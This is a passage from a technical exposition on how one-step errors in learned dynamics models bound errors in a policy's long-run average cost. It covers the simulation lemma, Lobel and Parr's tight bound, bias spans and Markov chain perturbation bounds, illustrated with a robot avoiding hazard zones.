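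In Song and Cai's simulations, the error of the simplest model they tested, a graph convolutional network, grew exponentially when it predicted networks in which a few nodes have very many links. Its mean squared error was 0.59 after one step, 248 after 8 steps, 3.5 × 10⁹ after 16 and 4.4 × 10²³ after 32. The square root of this error grew by a factor of about 2.8 per step from step 8 onwards, which is the steady growth that the recursion allows. Network density also affected the error. When they raised the chance of a link between two nodes from 2% to 20%, this model's error at 32 steps rose from 0.22 to about 10³¹.

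The other five models had median errors between 0.0002 and 0.0003 at 32 steps, lower than their errors after a single step. Song and Cai estimate that errors in the fully connected network are amplified by an average factor of 225 per step, but its median error after 32 steps was the lowest of the seven network types and showed no growth. A likely reason is that disturbances fade in the simulated system. When Song and Cai injected small errors into rollouts with fixed links, the errors soon died away.

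The amplification factor therefore predicts the size of the error poorly. Song and Cai claim only that it predicts the growth rate, but the median growth rates for the seven network types were all close to zero. The convolutional network's failure can't be attributed to accumulation alone, because its mean squared error after one step was already about 300 times that of the best standard alternative.

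Some models also predict which links will exist, and then errors in the nodes and errors in the links feed each other. Let x and y be the two errors. Leaving out the fresh errors, the recursion becomes

x(t+1) ≤ L_X·x(t) + L_A·y(t),

y(t+1) ≤ M_X·x(t) + M_A·y(t),

and the long-run growth factor of the bound is

½[L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4·L_A·M_X)].

The combined growth factor is larger than both L_X and M_A whenever the cross terms L_A and M_X are positive. For example, a robot might predict both its own position and a map of the zones. If each error alone shrinks to 0.9 of its size per step, but a fifth of each carries over into the other, the growth factor is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The errors can then grow together even though each would shrink alone. Song and Cai report that the combined factor exceeded the separate ones in all 108 models they trained to predict links. Positive cross terms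 guarantee that result, so it confirms only that the trained models had such terms.

In a less extreme setting, *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) compared two models that plan from camera images and share a general design but differ in training objective. One had lower prediction error at every horizon tested, and its advantage generally grew with the number of steps. Small differences in one-step accuracy can matter more over long rollouts, even when errors do not grow explosively.

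### The difference between two distributions

If the robot sometimes skids at random, a trajectory predicted by even a perfect model can differ from the real one, just as two tosses of the same coin can differ. We can instead compare the distributions over states after t steps in the environment and in the model. The total variation distance between them bounds the error in the predicted probability that the robot is in a zone at step t. This bound doesn't assume smoothness, so it holds even though the cost jumps at the edge of a zone.

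The total variation distance follows a recursion like the earlier one, but with a stretch factor of at most 1, because applying the same dynamics to two distributions can't reduce their overlap. The model's error adds at most δ per step, so after t steps the distance is at most tδ. It also can't exceed 1, the maximum for total variation.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this bound to analyse agents that choose an action by simulating its outcome and then evaluating the result. The error in the estimated value is at most the evaluation error plus the smaller of 1 and Hδ, where H is the number of simulated steps. With δ = 0.01, the bound is vacuous from 100 steps onwards. For a model that predicts the final reward directly, the bound has a single error term that does not contain H, but the model still has to learn the combined effect of all H steps, which may be harder.

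### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh published the first simulation lemma in 2002, as part of a study of efficient exploration. It uses a model's one-step errors to bound the error in a policy's total discounted value. Their version limits the error in each transition probability. Later versions limit the error in the whole next-state distribution, which is a stronger requirement when there are many states. With 1,000 possible next states, an error of 0.001 in each probability allows δ to be as large as 0.5.

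Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its expected discounted cost from state s in the true environment and V̂(s) the same quantity in the model. Both use the same cost function. Let P and P̂ now stand for the next-state distributions after averaging over the policy's actions, and let δ be the largest one-step error in any state. Then for every s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

To prove it, split each value into the cost now and the discounted cost from the next state onwards:

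V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′) and V̂(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s)V̂(s′).

The costs c(s) cancel when we subtract. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s)V(s′) then gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the error from using the wrong next-state distribution once. It is at most δ times the span of V, and the span is at most 1/(1 − γ) because discounted costs between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than that. The second sum is an average of later errors, so it is at most D, the largest value error in any state. So D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

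The number 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps matter under discounting. It appears twice in the bound because a wrong step can affect all later costs, and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which this can happen. That is the "horizon-squared" error that Luo and colleagues describe as a major issue in model learning. Multiplying by 1 − γ to get a cost per step removes one of the two factors:

error in the discounted cost rate ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

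The lemma is still a standard tool. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses it in this form, with an extra term for errors in the reward function. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that depend on the whole history, so the lemma also covers a robot that remembers which zones it has passed.

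The bound can be very loose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an example in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The model has only one uncertain transition to learn. With 25 samples of each state and action, the average error in the total value was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the error was 0.036 and the bound was 1.02. More data shrank both at the same rate, so the bound stayed about 28 times as large as the error.

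### Lobel and Parr's tight bound

For a long horizon, the lemma's bound on the difference between the two cost rates can exceed 1, even though both rates lie between 0 and 1 and so can differ by at most 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) attributes this to double counting. The recursive proof allows the model to misplace another δ of its probability at every step, and adds the full effect on later costs each time. After enough steps, the total misplaced probability exceeds 1.

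Lobel and Parr track what the two distributions still have in common instead. The overlap of two distributions is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus their total variation distance. Let p_t(s) and p̂_t(s) be the true and predicted probabilities of being in state s after t steps, and let m_t(s) be the smaller of them. Both the environment and the model have at least probability m_t(s) in state s. From there, both move to s′ with at least the smaller of the probabilities P(s′|s) and P̂(s′|s). Therefore

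m_{t+1}(s′) ≥ Σ m_t(s)·min(P(s′|s), P̂(s′|s)), summed over s.

For each s, summing the minimum over all s′ gives the overlap of the two next-state distributions, which is at least 1 − δ. The total overlap after each step is therefore at least 1 − δ times its value before the step. It starts at 1, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)^t.

With δ = 0.01, the two distributions share at least 60.5% of their probability mass after 50 steps, so the total variation distance between them is at most 0.395, compared with 0.5 from the linear bound. After 100 steps, the distance is at most 0.634, while the linear bound has reached 1.

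Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected cost at step t is off by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Weighting this by γ^t, adding up over all steps and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

error in the discounted cost rate ≤ γδ/(1 − γ + γδ).

Discounting by γ is equivalent to letting the run end with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the discounted cost rate is the expected cost at the last step before it ends. The environment and the model can be run side by side with shared random numbers, chosen so that the two runs separate with probability at most δ at each step. The bound is then the probability that they separate before they end. If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, separating and ending are almost equally likely at each step, so the bound is about one half.

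For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Approximate horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 9.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 99.99 | 0.99 |

The older lemma is nearly as good when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr show that it is the linear approximation to their bound for small errors. The difference matters when δ is comparable to 1 − γ or larger, which easily happens with the discount factors practitioners use.

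### A trap that the model expects to escape

Lobel and Parr's bound is the tightest possible given only γ and δ, because they construct an example that attains it exactly. In terms of costs, the example has one state that costs 1 per step and another that costs 0. In the true environment, the system always stays in the state where it starts. The model is correct about the zero-cost state, but it predicts that the system leaves the costly state with probability δ at each step.

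Suppose a robot starts inside a hazard zone with its wheels stuck, and its model predicts a 1% chance of getting free at each step. The true cost rate is 1. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a discounted rate of 0.50, so the error is 0.50, as in the table. With γ = 0.999, it predicts 0.09. In the model, the robot eventually gets free and never enters a zone again, so the predicted long-run average ĝ is 0, while the true average g is 1.

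Making the model more accurate doesn't help. If the predicted chance of getting free is one in a million, δ is 0.000001 and the robot takes a million steps on average to escape in the model. A finite delay doesn't change a long-run average, so the predicted rate is still 0 and the true rate is still 1. In the formula, γδ/(1 − γ + γδ) tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, for any positive δ. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so one-step error alone gives no useful bound on the long-run average unless δ = 0.

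Keeping γ at 0.99 doesn't avoid this, because the bound then covers only the discounted cost, which is low even for the robot that parks in a zone after 500 steps.

Regular resets limit the accumulation if the robot actually operates in episodes. Lobel and Parr also treat runs of H steps without discounting. In that case, the older argument bounds the error in the average cost per step by δ(H − 1)/2, and their own bound is slightly lower when Hδ is small. The earlier planner had a predicted rate of 0.05 and a limit of 0.06. If someone returns the robot to its starting position every 200 steps, δ must be at most about 0.0001 in every state to guarantee that the true rate is within the limit. Ensuring this through Pinsker's inequality would require an excess log loss of at most 0.00000002 nats, which is far too small to verify from a log.

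*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that a tighter analysis of the gap is impossible, so improvements must come from better training objectives. This is true if the analysis uses only the discount factor and the largest one-step error, but an analysis that also uses some property of the system can give a tighter bound. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) studies undiscounted problems in which costs accumulate until the system reaches a goal. It proves a simulation lemma under an extra condition that involves both the model's accuracy and the policy's expected total cost in the model. Accuracy alone would not be enough in the stuck robot example, because a smaller δ makes the model more accurate but lengthens the predicted time to escape, 1/δ, in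 the same proportion.

The robot with a predicted rate of 0.05 and a true rate of 0.10 also has δ = 0.01, but it can leave zones. If it starts on clear floor, its true probability of being in a zone after t steps is 0.10(1 − 0.8^t), and the model predicts 0.05(1 − 0.8^t). The difference never exceeds 0.05 because the robot keeps returning to clear floor, both in reality and in the model's predictions. This property, called recurrence, is the extra assumption that makes a long-run bound possible.

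## The exact relation between one-step error and average cost

Two robots in the opening section had the same predicted rate, 0.05, and the same one-step error, 0.01, but their true rates were 0.10 and 0.06. An exact formula for the gap between the true and predicted rates explains this difference using the bias function, with no horizon or discount factor. The formula requires the model to have a single long-run regime, so that the predicted rate ĝ is the same from every starting state.

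### The bias function

The bias h(s) is the total extra cost, compared with the long-run average, that a policy incurs because it starts in state s:

h(s) = E[(c₁ − g) + (c₂ − g) + (c₃ − g) + …], starting from s.

The first robot enters a zone from clear floor with probability 0.02 and leaves one with probability 0.18, so g is 0.10. If it starts inside a zone rather than on clear floor, its probability of being in a zone is higher by 1 at the first step, by 0.8 at the second and by 0.64 at the third. The difference is multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.18 = 0.8 at each step. These differences add up to 5, so starting inside a zone adds five violating steps in total. The bias is 4.5 inside a zone and −0.5 on clear floor, which gives a bias span of 5. The second robot enters with probability 0.06 and leaves with probability 0.94, so its starting state stops mattering after one step and its bias span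 is 1.

The infinite sum does not always converge. Ortner (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a system that switches between two states at every step. If one state costs 1 and the other 0, g is ½, and the running total from the costly state alternates between ½ and 0. The general definition of the bias uses the long-run average of the running total, which is ¼ from the costly state and −¼ from the other.

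The bias function satisfies the Poisson equation:

g + h(s) = c(s) + Σ P(s′|s)h(s′), summed over s′,

or g + h = c + Ph for short. Here P again stands for the next-state distributions after averaging over the policy's actions. In words, the extra cost of starting in s is the extra cost of the present step, c(s) − g, plus the expected bias of the next state. For the first robot on clear floor, the left side is 0.10 − 0.5 = −0.40, and the right side is 0 + 0.98 × (−0.5) + 0.02 × 4.5 = −0.40.

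Adding a constant to any solution h gives another solution, so the equation determines only the differences in h between states. By convention, h has average zero under μ. The formulas below use only differences in h, so they hold for any solution.

The model's Poisson equation is ĝ + ĥ = c + P̂ĥ. The designer knows c and P̂, so if there are finitely many states, the designer can set ĥ to zero in one state and solve a system of linear equations for ĝ and the other values of ĥ.

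### Two identities and their proofs

Write μf for the average of a function f over states, weighted by the true long-run shares μ. Averaging both sides of the model's Poisson equation in this way gives

ĝ + μĥ = μc + μP̂ĥ.

The term μc is the true rate g. Since one step of the true dynamics leaves the shares μ unchanged, μĥ = μPĥ. Substituting both and rearranging,

g − ĝ = μ(P − P̂)ĥ.

We can also start from the true Poisson equation and average it over the model's long-run shares μ̂. This gives g + μ̂h = μ̂c + μ̂Ph. Now μ̂c is ĝ, and μ̂h = μ̂P̂h, so

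g − ĝ = μ̂(P − P̂)h.

Written out, the identity with ĥ is

g − ĝ = Σ μ(s) Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]ĥ(s′).

The inner sum, over next states, is the amount by which the model underestimates the bias of the next state. The outer sum averages this amount over the states that the policy actually visits. The relation is exact even if the model is very inaccurate.

The designer can compute only part of each identity from the model. This part is the bias function in the identity with ĥ, where the true long-run shares μ are unknown, and the model's long-run shares in the identity with h, where the true bias function is unknown. In both identities, the designer knows only a bound on the size of P − P̂.

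Operations researchers use the version with h to study queues and similar systems. *Bounds on the bias terms for the Markov reward approach* (2019) describes the method. To assess the long-run performance of a system whose stationary distribution is unknown, the analyst finds a similar system whose stationary distribution is known, then bounds the differences in accumulated reward between states of the original system. According to the paper, this last step is tedious and often takes considerable insight into how the system behaves. However, the analyst knows the original system's transition probabilities, which the designer of a learned model does not.

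That gap is hard to fill with data. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, study planners that treat an estimated model as true. They cite results showing that it is in general impossible to estimate the bias span of the best policy to within a constant factor from a number of samples polynomial in the span and the numbers of states and actions. A designer also can't simply assume that ĥ is close to h. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) bounds the difference between two models' bias functions only when the one-step error is below a threshold, and this threshold is lower for systems that amplify small changes more strongly.

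The identity with ĥ is therefore more useful for a learned model. Another advantage is that its proof uses only the model's Poisson equation, not the true one. The identity therefore holds even if the real system has several places where the robot gets permanently stuck, with μ as the long-run shares from the actual starting state.

### The bias span replaces the horizon

In each state, the model's expected value for ĥ at the next state is off by at most δ × span(ĥ). Averaging over states gives

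|g − ĝ| ≤ span(ĥ) × mean δ,

where the mean is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment. Both robots meet this bound exactly. The first robot's model has a bias span of 5, and 5 × 0.01 is the true error of 0.05. The second robot's model has a bias span of 1, and 1 × 0.01 is the true error of 0.01.

Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, states the bound with the largest δ over all states instead of the mean. Only one of the two systems needs a single long-run regime, and the bound uses that system's bias span. The designer can therefore choose the model as that system and assume nothing about the real system except the limit on δ.

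The simulation lemma has the horizon 1/(1 − γ) where this bound has the bias span. The horizon enters the lemma's proof as a limit on the span of V, the expected discounted cost. If we keep the span itself, the proof gives

error in the discounted cost rate ≤ γδ × span(V).

For the first robot, span(V) is 1/(1 − 0.8γ). With γ = 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps, but span(V) is just under 5. As γ approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit while span(V) approaches the bias span. The lemma therefore fails for long-run averages only because it replaces the span with the largest value that the discount factor allows. Zurek and Chen report a similar relation for optimal policies. They show that the span of the optimal discounted values is at most twice the optimal bias span for any discount factor, provided that every state that matters in the long run can be reached from every other under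 some policy.

The new bound also holds for the robot with its wheels stuck in a zone. Its model has a bias span of 1/δ, the predicted time to escape, so the bound is 1, equal to the true error.

### The same error with short and long visits

Suppose a robot's true probability of entering a zone is a = 0.002 per step. The model's estimate is 0.001, but its estimate of the probability b of leaving is exact. The total variation error is 0.001 on clear floor and 0 inside a zone. Because the chain has two states, the long-run share of violating steps is a/(a + b), and the bias span is 1/(a + b).

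| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average visit to a zone | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
| True rate g | 1.96% | 66.7% |
| Predicted rate ĝ | 0.99% | 50% |
| Error g − ĝ | 0.0097 | 0.167 |
| True share of time on clear floor | 0.980 | 0.333 |
| Bias span in the model | 9.90 | 500 |
| Predicted share of time on clear floor | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| True bias span | 9.80 | 333 |

We can check the identity with ĥ by multiplying the true share on clear floor by the error of 0.001 and the model's bias span. This gives 0.980 × 0.001 × 9.90 = 0.0097 when b = 0.1, and 0.333 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.167 when b = 0.001. The identity with h uses the predicted share and the true span instead, and gives the same results, 0.990 × 0.001 × 9.80 = 0.0097 and 0.500 × 0.001 × 333 = 0.167.

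The same one-step error affects the average cost about 17 times as much when visits are long. The model's bias span is about 50 times as large, but the robot spends only a third as much of its time on clear floor, where the model is wrong, and 50/3 is about 17.

The relative error, unlike the absolute error, is larger with short visits. The true rate is almost twice the predicted rate with short visits, but only a third higher with long visits. A designer whose limit is 1.5% would wrongly approve the robot with short visits, even though the absolute error is less than one percentage point.

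The designer doesn't know the true share of time on clear floor. If the designer knows only that δ is at most 0.001 in every state, the bound is the predicted rate plus 0.001 times the model's bias span. With b = 0.1 this is 1.98%, just above the true 1.96%. With b = 0.001 it is 50% plus 50%, or 100%, which is a trivial bound.

The identities are exact because each combines one quantity from the model with one from the real system. Using the model's quantities for both factors gives only a linear approximation around the model. With b = 0.001, this approximation puts the error at 0.500 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.25, while the true error is 0.167.

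### The time it takes to get out of trouble

A designer can use mean first passage times to bound the bias span without solving the Poisson equation. The mean first passage time τ(s,s′) is the expected number of steps the policy takes to first reach s′ from s.

Suppose a robot starts in s and we follow it until it first reaches s′. Each step on the way costs at most 1 − g more than the average. From then on, its expected extra cost is the bias of s′. Therefore

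h(s) − h(s′) ≤ (1 − g) × τ(s,s′).

Ortner's chapter gives this argument but leaves out the factor 1 − g, which makes little difference when violations are rare. For the first robot, the expected time to leave a zone is 1/0.18, or about 5.6 steps. Multiplying 1/0.18 by 1 − g = 0.9 gives 5, which is exactly the bias span.

The bias span is therefore at most the expected time to get from the state with the highest bias to the state with the lowest. Many papers use a looser bound, the diameter, which for a fixed policy is the largest expected passage time between any two states. For example, *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) bounds the difference between two long-run averages by the one-step error times the span of accumulated reward, then bounds that span by a diameter.

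For the first robot, the diameter is 50 because the robot takes an average of 50 steps to run into a zone from clear floor. The bound on the rate error is then 0.50 instead of 0.05. The diameter also grows as zones become harder to find, but sensitivity to model error depends on how long the robot takes to recover from a violation. The diameter therefore overstates the sensitivity of a robot that rarely enters a zone.

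Ortner's note also gives an exact expression for the bias. Up to a constant,

h(s) = −Σ μ(s′)c(s′)τ(s,s′), summed over all s′ other than s.

When costs are 0 or 1, only violating states contribute to the sum, so a state has a high bias if violating states are close to it. For the first robot, the sum on clear floor has one term, −0.10 × 50 = −5. Inside a zone the sum has no terms and equals 0, so the difference is again 5.

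The layout of the floor greatly affects these times. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) includes two networks that illustrate this, a ring on which the system moves to either neighbour with equal probability and a star in which every trip goes through a hub. Suppose a robot wanders around a circular corridor of 100 cells, one of which is a hazard, and moves each way with probability ¼ per step. The paper's formulas give a bias span of 50. With 1,000 cells the span is 500, although the robot spends only 0.1% of its time in the hazard. In a star with one hazardous side room, if the robot returns from a side room to the hub with probability 0.18 per step, the span is about 5.6 however many rooms there are.

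### Condition numbers for Markov chains

Mathematicians studied the effect of transition errors on long-run behaviour well before anyone trained policies in learned models. Abbas and colleagues trace the subject to a pioneering paper by Schweitzer, published in 1968, which already writes the stationary distribution of a changed chain as a series in the size of the change. The basic step of that series, which they call the update formula, is in our notation

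μ = μ̂ + μ(P − P̂)D̂.

The matrix D̂ is the model's deviation matrix. Its (s, s′) entry is the total number of extra visits to s′ from starting in s, compared with the long-run average. Multiplying D̂ by the costs gives ĥ, so multiplying the whole formula by the costs gives the identity with ĥ.

Most later work leaves costs aside and bounds the distance between the stationary distributions:

total variation distance between μ and μ̂ ≤ κ × largest δ.

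The factor κ is a condition number, which depends on only one of the two chains. The bound also holds for the rate error under any cost function with values between 0 and 1. Seneta's condition number is half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows of the deviation matrix. It equals the largest bias span that such a cost function can have. Abbas and colleagues report that Seneta's was one of the two best in Cho and Meyer's 2001 comparison of the known condition numbers.

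In 2000, Cho and Meyer proved that the error in a single state's long-run share is at most the state's true share, times the longest expected time to reach it from any other state, times the largest δ. For the first robot's zone, this bound is 0.10 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.05. Ortner's note shows that the formula is the bias-span bound for a cost function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It also shows that Cho and Meyer's assumption that the changed chain is recurrent is unnecessary.

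*Kemeny's constant minimization for reversible Markov chains via structure-preserving perturbations* (2025) describes Kemeny's constant as the expected number of steps from a starting state to a destination chosen at random according to the stationary distribution. The constant is the same for every starting state, which puzzled people for decades. Ortner explains this by supposing that every state costs 1. The formula for the bias in terms of passage times then becomes minus Kemeny's constant, and the bias can't vary because no starting state is better than another.

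A result that Hunter published in 2006 leads to a bound on the rate error of Kemeny's constant times the largest δ. Ortner's chapter derives this and adds the largest error in the cost function, if that is learned too. (Ortner prints Hunter's bound on the stationary distributions themselves with an extra factor of ½, which can't be right. For the first robot it would allow a total variation distance of 0.025, and the actual distance is 0.05. The bound on the rate is correct.)

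Other condition numbers measure how quickly the starting state stops mattering. The ergodicity coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two states. For the first robot it is 0.8, so the condition number in Seneta's 1988 bound is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This condition number is easy to compute, but when two states have no next state in common, as is normal on a large floor, the coefficient is 1 and the bound is useless.

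The remedy is to compare distributions after N steps instead of one. *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (Mao and Song, 2020) proves a bound of this type for general state spaces, including continuous ones, with the condition number 2N/(1 − coefficient).

Mitrophanov's 2005 bounds and Mao and Song's main bound are both based on the speed of convergence to the stationary distribution μ. This speed can be measured using d(n), the summed absolute difference between μ and the distribution after n steps from the worst starting state. The sum of d(n) over all n is a valid condition number, and it is 9 for the first robot. A simpler measure is the mixing time, the number of steps until d(n) is at most ½. Zurek and Chen show that the bias span is at most three times the mixing time. The first robot's mixing time is 6, so its bias span is at most 18.

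Several of these numbers coincide for the first robot only because its chain has just two states. Suppose that the robot's state also includes the lights in the room, which switch on or off with probability 0.001 at each step and affect neither its movements nor its costs. The multipliers of the largest δ, computed from the true dynamics, are then as follows:

| Multiplier | First robot | First robot with lights |
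|---|---|---|
| Bias span | 5 | 5 |
| From the one-step ergodicity coefficient | 5 | 500 |
| Kemeny's constant | 5 | 510 |
| Summed distance from μ | 9 | 502 |
| Three times the mixing time | 18 | 1,041 |
| Diameter | 50 | 1,090 |

All of them except the bias span rise because the lights change slowly. The others have to cover every possible cost function, including one that assigns a cost to steps with the lights on. A designer who knows the cost function and can compute the bias function doesn't need that generality. For large systems, though, the bias function often can't be computed. Abbas and colleagues note that the deviation matrix is usually unknown in closed form or prohibitively complex, and then an estimate of the speed of convergence may be all that is available.

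### Where the bound is loose

Signed errors can cancel in the identity, but the bound adds up their sizes. Suppose the first robot's model halves both probabilities, to 0.01 for entering and 0.09 for leaving. In the model, visits to zones are half as frequent and last twice as long, so the predicted rate is still 0.10, the true rate. The model's bias span is 10. Its error is 0.01 on clear floor, where the robot spends 90% of its time, and 0.09 inside a zone. The mean δ is therefore 0.018, and the bound on the rate error is 10 × 0.018 = 0.18.

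In the identity, the error on clear floor contributes 0.90 × 0.01 × 10 = +0.09, because the model underestimates the chance of entering a zone. The model also underestimates the chance of leaving, so the error inside a zone contributes 0.10 × (−0.09) × 10 = −0.09, which cancels the first contribution.

Abbas and colleagues discuss a bound that is exactly zero in such cases because it keeps the signs of the errors until the end. But it requires the full difference between the two transition matrices and applies only if that difference is small enough. They also prove that bounds based on a condition number don't become tighter relative to the true error as the model improves. If all the errors shrink in proportion, the ratio of the bound to the true error generally tends to a limit above 1.

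Errors in details that don't affect the bias also loosen the bound. Suppose the model predicts the robot's movements perfectly but gives the lights a switching probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. The total variation error is 0.099 in every state, so the bound is 5 × 0.099, about 0.50, although the predicted rate is correct. The bias ĥ doesn't depend on the lights, so (P − P̂)ĥ is zero. Measuring the error only through ĥ leaves out the lights, like the wall colour in the earlier example. This error is also easier to estimate from a log, because the value of ĥ at one recorded next state is an unbiased estimate of its expected value.

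Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, object to using any single condition number, because in many chains the stationary distribution is extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and hardly sensitive to others. In their example, a simplified problem from statistical physics, all eight condition numbers from a standard survey grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while many of the sensitivities to individual transition probabilities stay bounded.

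Their formula for these sensitivities has a simple meaning in terms of the bias. If a small probability ε moves from staying in state i to going from i to j, the average cost changes by about

ε × μ(i) × [h(j) − h(i)].

An error therefore matters if the policy often visits i and the biases of i and j are very different. For the robot, it is harmful to confuse clear floor with a zone but not to confuse two patches of clear floor.

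Thiede and colleagues also bound relative errors, which matter when violations are rare. The relative sensitivity of the long-run shares to the transition from i to j is at most one divided by the probability that the system, starting from i, visits j before it returns to i. For a robot that enters a zone with probability 0.001, this bound is 1,000, which is consistent with the earlier example in which an error of 0.001 almost doubled the rate. To bound errors that are not tiny, the method needs a lower limit on each transition probability, and every state must be reachable from every other through transitions whose lower limits are positive. A log with no recorded entries into a zone may not provide a positive lower limit for entering it.

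### Costs over a finite run

The bias function also shows how far a finite run can depart from the long-run average. The Poisson equation says that the cost at each step is g, plus the bias of the present state, minus the expected bias of the next one. When we add this up over T steps, all of the biases cancel except the first and the last:

expected cost over T steps = Tg + h(start) − E[h(state after T steps)].

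The expected cost therefore differs from Tg by at most the bias span, however long the run. The first robot has a long-run rate of 0.10 violations per step, so Tg is 100 for a run of 1,000 steps. Over that run, the robot is expected to commit 99.5 violations if it starts on clear floor and 104.5 if it starts in a zone.

The correction is much larger when visits are long. The robot with a = 0.002 and b = 0.001 has a true rate of 66.7% and a bias span of 333. If it starts on clear floor, the expected share of violations in its first 1,000 steps is about 46%. A designer who tested it for 1,000 steps would probably see a rate below the model's prediction of 50%, and might conclude that the model overestimates the rate.

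The same calculation works with the model's bias function along a real run. The model's errors now leave a term behind at each step, and the result is

expected cost per step over T steps ≤ ĝ + span(ĥ) × (mean δ + 1/T),

where the mean is over the states and actions in the run. For the first robot over 1,000 steps, this is 0.05 + 5 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.105. The expected rate from clear floor is 0.0995.

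The formula is redundant if someone has already run the policy and logged T steps, because counting the violations in the log gives the same information with less work. If the designer instead subtracts the expected value of ĥ under the model from ĥ at each next state and averages the differences, the result is the observed violation rate minus ĝ, to within span(ĥ)/T.

Ortner's note also includes a lemma that allows for chance variation between runs and bounds the total over one run with any chosen confidence. Restated for costs, it adds span(ĥ) × √(2 ln(1/p)/T) to the bound on the average, where p is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With p = 1%, this adds 0.015 for the first robot over a million steps but 0.15 over 10,000, which is more than the true rate. The usual normal approximation for this chain adds only about 0.02 over 10,000 steps, so the lemma is very conservative.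 However, the approximation requires knowledge of the true dynamics, while the lemma requires only a limit on δ.

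## Recurrence: why a bound needs the system to recover

The bias span, which converts one-step error into rate error, is finite only if the effect of a bad start eventually dies out. A bound on the long-run rate therefore assumes that the system recovers from failures. Specifically, it assumes that under every policy the planner might choose, the system has one long-run regime and returns to it quickly enough. Each part of this assumption can be false even when the model's one-step predictions are almost perfect.

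### A permanent failure

Suppose a robot never enters a hazard zone while its steering works. At each step the steering fails with probability 0.001, and the robot then slides into a zone and stays there. The designers' log contains no failures, so their model gives failure a probability of zero. The one-step error δ is only 0.001. But the robot never fails in the model, so the predicted rate ĝ is 0, while the real robot fails after 1,000 steps on average, so the true long-run rate g is 1.

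A smaller δ doesn't help, just as it didn't for the robot whose wheels were stuck in a zone. Even if the steering fails with probability one in a billion, g is still 1 and ĝ is still 0.

The bias-span bound holds for this robot but is uninformative. A robot that starts with working steering has on average 1,000 fewer violations than one that starts with broken steering, so the true bias span is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

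The designers can't compute the true span, and the model's span depends on what the model predicts after a failure, for which they have no data. Suppose they use the rule that Luo and colleagues describe and assign a uniform distribution over all states to anything missing from the log. A failed robot in the model then jumps to a random state at the next step. With 100 states, the model's bias span is about 1.01, because the modelled robot recovers from failure almost at once. Multiplying this span by 0.001, the only error they could measure on held-out data, gives a bound of 0.1%. That bound is wrong because it should use the error in the states that the real robot visits. The real robot ends up spending all its time in the failed state, where δ is 0.99, so the correct bound is 1.01 × 0.99, or about 100%.

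### Separate long-run regimes

If the model instead correctly predicts that a failed robot stays failed, it has two long-run regimes, with rates of 0 and 1. No single ĝ then solves the model's Poisson equation, so the bias span is undefined.

Tiny transition probabilities determine how a real system divides its time between two such regimes. Suppose the steering fails with probability p per step, a broken robot gets repaired with probability q per step, and the model sets both to zero. The true rate is p/(p + q). If p and q are both one in a million, the rate is 50%. If p stays the same and q is nine in a million, the rate is 10%. The model is the same in both cases and δ is below 0.00001, but the true rate depends on the ratio of p to q, which the model leaves out.

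### How quickly the system returns

A single regime isn't enough if the system takes too long to return to it. Let the steering again fail with probability 0.001, and suppose the model misses this but correctly predicts how long repairs take. The predicted rate is 0 and δ is 0.001 throughout:

| Mean time to repair | True rate | Bound on the rate (δ × the model's bias span) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.99% | 1% |
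| 100 steps | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 steps | 50% | 100% |
| Never | 100% | None |

For larger systems, designers need a condition that limits the recovery time without a list of every possible failure. One such condition is minorization. It requires a fixed distribution ρ and a number α > 0 such that, for all states s and s′,

P(s′|s) ≥ α·ρ(s′).

In other words, at each step there is at least probability α that the system's next state is drawn from ρ, regardless of its current state.

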